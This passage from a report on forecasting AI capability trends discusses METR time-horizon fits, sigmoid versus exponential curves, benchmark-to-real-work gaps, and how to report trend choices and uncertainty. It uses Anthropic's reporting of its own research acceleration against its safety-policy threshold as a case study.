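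A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Near that point, o3 (April 2025) and Grok 4 (July) had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on METR's original tasks, so the curve's ceiling must be around 200 minutes. Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the fit, scored 289 minutes on the same tasks, though with a wide interval. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours on the enlarged set. Even if the new tasks raise the ceiling by 55%, as they raised GPT-5's horizon, it would be just over five hours, so the simple sigmoid failed within months.

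Ge and colleagues also propose a model with separate base and reasoning components:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Base capability (b) and reasoning (r) are both sigmoids, and the r term applies only to models trained to reason. The inflection point is 21 November 2024 for b and 6 June 2026 for r. The idea is that reasoning took over as the source of growth when base models began to level off, so the total kept looking exponential. It would stop doing so without another breakthrough of similar size.

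This version stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. If that exponential passes near GPT-5.1 Codex Max, at 173 minutes, it reaches about 6.4 hours by July. The reasoning component is then just past its midpoint and can at most double the total, so the plateau should be around 13 hours, or a little more if base capability is still rising. Opus 4.6 had nearly reached that level in February, and a work-week horizon in September would be about three times the plateau. The new tasks make the comparison inexact, but the later results are clear evidence against this projection too.

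Ge and colleagues wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They acknowledge that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them. Their error figures also call for caution because they evidently reflect how each curve was fitted as well as its shape. Their two-part exponential has more parameters than METR's plain exponential, yet its mean squared error is 2,875, compared with 340 for METR's.

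A future plateau remains possible. METR rejects the logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown, but it adds that the early part of such a curve looks exponential. Small changes in the data can therefore greatly change the estimated ceiling, so failed sigmoid forecasts are weak evidence of where a real ceiling might be.

### Will the fast pace fade?

The previous section mentioned a forecast that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of compute. The forecaster expects the doubling time to return to seven months, from 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025. Even after the slowdown, the two years of faster growth would leave time horizons about ten times as long as if the doubling time had stayed at seven months.

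The effect on a forecast depends on when the slowdown comes. Suppose that, starting from Opus 4.6, the doubling time is 88.6 days before the slowdown and 196.5 days after it. A slowdown at the end of 2026 would delay when models reach a month-long horizon by only nine days, since they would almost have reached it by then. But it would delay a year-long horizon by 13 months, from November 2027 to December 2028. A slowdown in mid-2026 would delay the month-long horizon from January to August 2027.

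According to Metavert, horizons at 80% success rose only from 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 between November 2025 and February 2026. This briefly looked like evidence of a slowdown, but Claude Mythos Preview then reached about four hours.

The reported doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 is no sign of a slowdown either. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, though METR was not confident in that conclusion. The forecaster's window runs to the end of 2027, so the prediction could still come true.

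### What counts as success?

A forecaster also has to choose what success rate to require of the AI. In the reanalysis with four shapes, the exponential reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 at 50% success. At 80%, it reaches that horizon in February 2029 for tasks of average difficulty for their length, or in October 2030 for tasks picked at random. The date for random tasks is later because the hardest ones lower the average success rate more than the easiest ones raise it.

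METR researchers questioned the size of that gap. The reanalysis gave one model, probably Opus 4.5, an 80% horizon of 110 minutes on average tasks and 5 minutes on random ones, while METR's own estimate was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR suggested that the reanalysis had treated errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans as real differences in difficulty.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which it is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. This standard is lower for longer tasks, because people also fail those more often. The horizon defined this way doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. When the success curves for humans and AI are nearly parallel, a small improvement in the AI moves their crossing point a long way, which may explain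 part of the difference.

### Do benchmark forecasts apply to real work?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that benchmark extrapolations overstate what AI can do in real research. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes in Google's internal data and about 16 minutes in OpenAI's, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

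For comparison, he converted models' ECI scores into time horizons, counting every five points as one doubling. The results were about six and nine hours, which are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's, respectively. He finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated real task lengths more than 100-fold.

Part of this gap was expected, because METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and they take longer than people who already know the project. Naam puts that difference at up to tenfold, which leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that models do much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. In METR's November tests, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

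A constant gap of a factor of 33 would delay a forecast by about five doublings, or 22 months at 131 days per doubling, without changing its slope. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing, based on the slow rise in OpenAI's 80% horizon mentioned earlier.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length, which allow a rough check. The last two rows of the table come from fitting METR's S-shaped curve through the middle of each range.

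| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Both horizons come from the same success rates, but they grew at different speeds because agents improved more on long tasks, which made the fitted curve shallower. A curve through two points is only a rough guide, especially at 80%, which is far above any observed rate. But it suggests that Naam's claim of a widening gap depends heavily on the success rate he chose.

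The overall success rate also depends on the mix of work. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing code for the systems that run its models. If researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, the overall rate will understate their progress.

For someone who needs reliable work without supervision, the 80% level is still more relevant. Going from 16 minutes to a month of OpenAI's research tasks takes 9.3 doublings. That would take until early 2030 at 131 days per doubling, or until the early 2040s at the much slower pace implied by the last row of the table.

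## How should a report present its choice of trend and its uncertainty?

A report should give enough detail for a reader to refit the trend, and it should show what other reasonable fits would have found. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a speed-up comes from the scores or from the choice of trend. The report should also separate error in the scores from uncertainty about the shape of the trend, because an ordinary confidence interval covers only the error in the scores.

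### What a reader needs to check a trend

The last column of the table separates published recommendations from inferences based on the AI cases described so far.

| What to report | Why | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The series and its version date | New tasks can change the slope, as METR's larger task set did | Inference |
| The models included and how each is dated | Adding other developers' models lowers METR's slope ratio for Anthropic | Inference |
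| The baseline period and when the analyst chose it | An analyst who picks the period after seeing the scores can pick the most striking result | Published, for experiments |
| Fits with and without the surge | Including the surge hides part of it, and excluding it assumes that it is over | Published, for excluded data in general |
| The range of plausible breakpoints | The best date on TasteVal came first in only 48% of bootstrap draws | Inference |
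| Rival curves | Four shapes of growth fitted METR's results about equally well but gave very different forecasts | Published |
| The result of an out-of-sample test | The simple sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted without one failed within months | Inference |

The published recommendations come from psychology, where researchers had found that small undisclosed choices in an analysis could make almost any result look significant. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, asked researchers to decide in advance when to stop collecting data. They also asked anyone who excluded observations to report the results with those observations included. An analyst of AI trends who chooses where a baseline ends has the same freedom as an experimenter who chooses when to stop collecting data.

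The choice of models can matter as much as the choice of period. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's ratio for Anthropic fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A reader who sees only the 1.9 can't tell that the ratio depends on which models are included.

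A report should also state how it dates models, especially unreleased ones. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points to the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees, which puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. If the report states its rule, readers can check that it dates older models the same way.

A report should repeat the baseline's dates wherever it repeats a ratio between two rates of progress, because even attentive readers can lose track of them. METR's broader judgement compares Anthropic's pace in October 2026 with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes the comparison period as the previous twelve months. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* quotes METR comparing the past year's progress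 with the two years from October 2023. These descriptions are interchangeable only if Anthropic's pace was constant throughout.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Each score has an error, because a different set of test problems would have given a different number. The slope has an error because the analyst estimates it from a few scores. The form of the trend is also uncertain, since the true path may be a curve rather than a line, or the pace may change after the last score.

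These uncertainties grow at different rates as a forecast extends further ahead. Suppose a forecaster fits a line to the latest eight scores of the invented index, with 2-point noise. The next table gives 95% margins for the error in a single score and for the effect of error in the slope. It represents uncertainty about the form of the trend by the gap between the true line and the quadratic fitted earlier to the 16 noise-free scores.

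| Years ahead | Error in one score | Effect of error in the slope | Gap between line and quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±4 | ±1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | ±4 | ±3 | 5 |
| 2 | ±4 | ±6 | 12 |
| 3 | ±4 | ±9 | 24 |

Six months ahead, the error in a single score is the largest of the three sources of uncertainty. Three years ahead, the choice of curve matters far more than either kind of statistical error. An interval that leaves out the choice of curve can therefore be adequate for the next model but much too narrow for a distant threshold.

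Kwa and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2025. One of their figures shows how sensitive their forecast date for a month-long time horizon was to several sources of error. For each source, they randomly perturbed their data 10,000 times and recalculated the date. In a note with the figure, they warn that it leaves out future changes in the trend and the possibility that the tasks represent real work poorly, and that these two factors accounted for most of their uncertainty.

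Running more perturbations would have estimated the edges of the interval more precisely, but every perturbation would still have assumed that the trend continues.

The choice of period affected their forecast more than a tenfold measurement error would have. If all their horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, the forecast would move by about two years, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings of seven months each. Fitting only the 2024 and 2025 models moved it by about two and a half years.

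The interval stated in METR's work on Anthropic also understates the full uncertainty. Brinsa reports that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around the 1.9 ratio covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This uncertainty is partly about the shape of the trend, because stretching the scale can change whether the trend is straight or bent.

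The low end matters most here, because a ratio of 1.5 is a large speed-up and 1.1 is hardly any. Someone who knew only the first interval would think the data ruled out a nearly unchanged pace.

Reporting the three uncertainties separately is better than merging them into one wide range, because each has a different remedy. More test problems reduce the error in a score, and more models or a longer period reduce the error in the slope. Neither does much to settle the form of the trend if the alternatives rest on assumptions that the data can't test. In that case, the analyst has to show the rival fits and wait for later models.

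### Showing every defensible fit

Psychologists have developed a systematic way to show rival fits. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, note that raw data must be processed before analysis and that there are often several reasonable ways to do it. They list the options at each step, build a dataset for every combination, and run the same analysis on all of them. When they did this for a published study of fertility and attitudes to religion and politics, they found that the statistical significance of its results depended heavily on how the data were processed.

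Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, extend the idea to choices in the analysis itself. The analyst lists every specification (a complete set of choices) that is valid, sensible for the question and not a duplicate of another. A chart shows the estimates in order of size, with marks below each one for the choices behind it. Readers can see how far the estimates vary and which choices change them. In one example, they ran 1,728 specifications to test a claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people, and very few gave a significant result.

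An analyst might fit a capability trend using every combination of three starting dates, four breakpoints, two sets of models and two rules for dating the models. That gives 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 ratios of the slope after the breakpoint to the slope before it. If nearly all of them exceed 1.5, the speed-up doesn't depend on one convenient choice. If the ratio is high only with one starting date, a chart of all 48 ratios will show that.

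The 48 results all come from the same few models, though, so they are not independent evidence. An unusually high score for the newest model raises most of them together. Simonsohn and colleagues account for this kind of dependence by testing all the specifications jointly, rerunning each one on resampled data that contain no effect. An analyst could do the same with artificial series that have no break, like those Jaffe and Sherburn created for TasteVal.

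Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that these displays often give weak analyses the same standing as strong ones. In their view, two options should be shown together only if they are equally justified, or if there is real doubt about which is better. If one option uses a worse measure or answers a different question, adding it widens the range of results without making it more informative. A large display can then hide a real effect while looking especially thorough.

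A specification chart would show Anthropic's two early ratios for Claude Mythos Preview, 1.86 and 4.28, as one dot each, although the higher one depended on a single model after the break. Near-duplicate specifications cause a similar distortion, because an analyst who tries ten late breakpoints and two early ones will get a median that mostly reflects the late ones.

These are good reasons to limit the set of fits, but not to go back to a single preferred one. For example, an analyst can require at least three models on each side of a breakpoint and state that rule before calculating any ratios. An analyst can also filter fits by how well they forecast later data, as Epoch AI did when it compared eight curves and kept only those that forecast about as well as the best. The report should still list the fits it dropped and explain why it dropped them.

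When only a few options are reasonable, a report may not need a full chart. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (August 2026) uses a seven-month window, stated in advance, and then a 13-month window. The two windows give opposite answers, so the paper claims only what holds under both.

Stating the window first kept Zhu from picking the more interesting answer, and showing the other window let readers see how fragile that answer was. However, the rule can reject a real change if it is recent. A change that began six months ago fills most of a seven-month window but less than half of a 13-month one. It is then more accurate to conclude that the two windows give different results than that nothing changed.

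### How Anthropic reported its own acceleration

METR's reviews of two Anthropic risk reports show what can go wrong when a company presents evidence about its own pace. The first, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, covers the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research was very low. The argument relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model.

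METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the other weaknesses mentioned earlier. If all 15 people in a survey answer no, the share of all staff who would answer yes could still be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level.

Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative answer. A single answer may not change a conclusion, but this error counted missing data as support for the company's case. Someone fitting a trend would make the same mistake by treating an untested model as one that failed to set a record.

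METR objected to the argument itself, saying Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. Asking whether a model can replace a researcher doesn't measure how much faster researchers work with it. METR recommended better surveys and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that might give earlier warning.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. So a conclusion can be right even when the published case for it is inadequate, but readers who have only that case can't tell whether the conclusion is right.

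In an August report, Anthropic presented more direct evidence about its pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The blog post *AI hallucinating misleading information* notes that Anthropic's report also showed capabilities growing faster than a straight line, although Anthropic did not consider its threshold met.

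METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Brinsa's details from the private version of Anthropic's report help to explain why. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration factor was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from other figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

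METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both phrases are true of Anthropic's estimate of 1.97, but they leave very different impressions. If that estimate had a 95% margin of only ±0.3, the chance that the true value was above 2 would be about 42%. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance somewhat. It could have avoided misleading readers by giving the number and its margin.

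Anthropic had reasons to withhold some of its evidence, but a report can still make clear what is missing. For its own assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and described the redactions that mattered to its conclusions. Readers can't check the withheld data, but they can see which conclusions depend on it.

### When a threshold depends on a slope ratio

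The wording of these reports matters because Anthropic has tied safety measures to a doubling of its pace. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by that point the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

Cotra summarises the threshold in the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026. To meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research. It must also be plausible that AI automating research caused the increase, rather than more compute or other inputs. Shortly before METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, based on the public version of the assessment. She did not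 work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

A fixed past period is a sensible baseline because it excludes the surge. A rolling baseline would eventually include the surge, so a developer could pass the test by maintaining the faster pace.

But fixing the period doesn't determine the earlier rate. The next table compares the later slope on METR's graph, about 29 AECI points a year, with three estimates of Anthropic's earlier slope.

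| Source of the earlier slope | Points a year | Ratio | At least double? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 system card | 13.6 | 2.13 | Yes |
| METR's graph | about 15 | 1.9 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview system card, with the break at Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 1.85 | No |

Anthropic may have re-estimated the scores between these publications, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, a difference of two points a year in the baseline is enough to change the conclusion, even if the recent models' scores stay the same.

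The phrase "fastest sustained rate" leaves more room for judgment. On the public ECI, the pace after April 2024 was 1.85 times the average pace before it, but only 1.06 times the pace in the 15 months up to GPT-4. The 2024 speed-up therefore looks close to a doubling unless those 15 months count as sustained, in which case it almost disappears. A policy could avoid this ambiguity by setting a minimum duration and number of models for a sustained rate.

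Picking the fastest of several periods also biases the baseline upward, which makes the threshold harder to reach. When scores are noisy, the period with the steepest line is often one where chance made progress look faster than it was.

"Twice as fast" can also refer to different comparisons. *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes a definition based on "pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", which compares the present with the past. Benzinga describes a comparison with how fast the work would move today without AI. The company in the earlier example, whose pace has doubled but would be 1.2 times the old one without AI, is twice as fast by the first comparison but only 1.67 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2) by the second.

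Rodriguez describes the threshold as two years of progress in one, which can be reached months after the pace has doubled. If the pace rises steadily from the old rate to twice that rate over a year, that year contains only 1.5 years' worth of progress. If it keeps rising at the same speed, the latest twelve months will contain two years' worth after another six months, when the pace is 2.5 times the old one. A threshold based on a full year of progress is less sensitive to one lucky score, but it reacts later.

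Finally, before it knows the result, a company should state how its threshold will account for uncertainty. One option is to act when the central estimate reaches 2. Another is to wait until the whole 95% interval is above 2, but a company whose true pace was exactly double would then trigger the threshold only about 2.5% of the time. A third is to act as soon as the interval includes 2, which METR's interval for Anthropic already does. That rule suits an early warning, where missing an acceleration is worse than a false alarm, but very noisy data would trigger it too easily.

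### An example of a well-reported trend

The following paragraph uses invented numbers to report a trend with the details from the checklist:

> The index (version of 1 March 2027) includes 18 record-setting models from four developers, dated by public release from January 2023 to February 2027. In January 2026, before any later scores existed, the analysts chose January 2023 to December 2025 as the baseline. The index rose by 10 points a year in that period (95% interval 8 to 12) and has risen by 16 a year since (11 to 21), a ratio of 1.6 (1.1 to 2.3). The newest model scored 150, give or take 3, which is 7 points above the baseline trend but about 4 above a line through all 18 models. Breakpoints from September 2025 to March 2026 fit almost equally well and give ratios of 1.4 to 1.8. A smooth curve fits about as well as two lines, so the change may have been gradual. Fitted only to data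 up to September 2026, two lines predicted the next three models' scores to within 2 points, while a single line was 3 to 5 points too low. Progress has probably sped up, but the scores don't show whether the pace has doubled. The index would reach 170 in mid-2028 at the recent pace or in early 2029 at the old one. Both dates assume a constant pace from now on.
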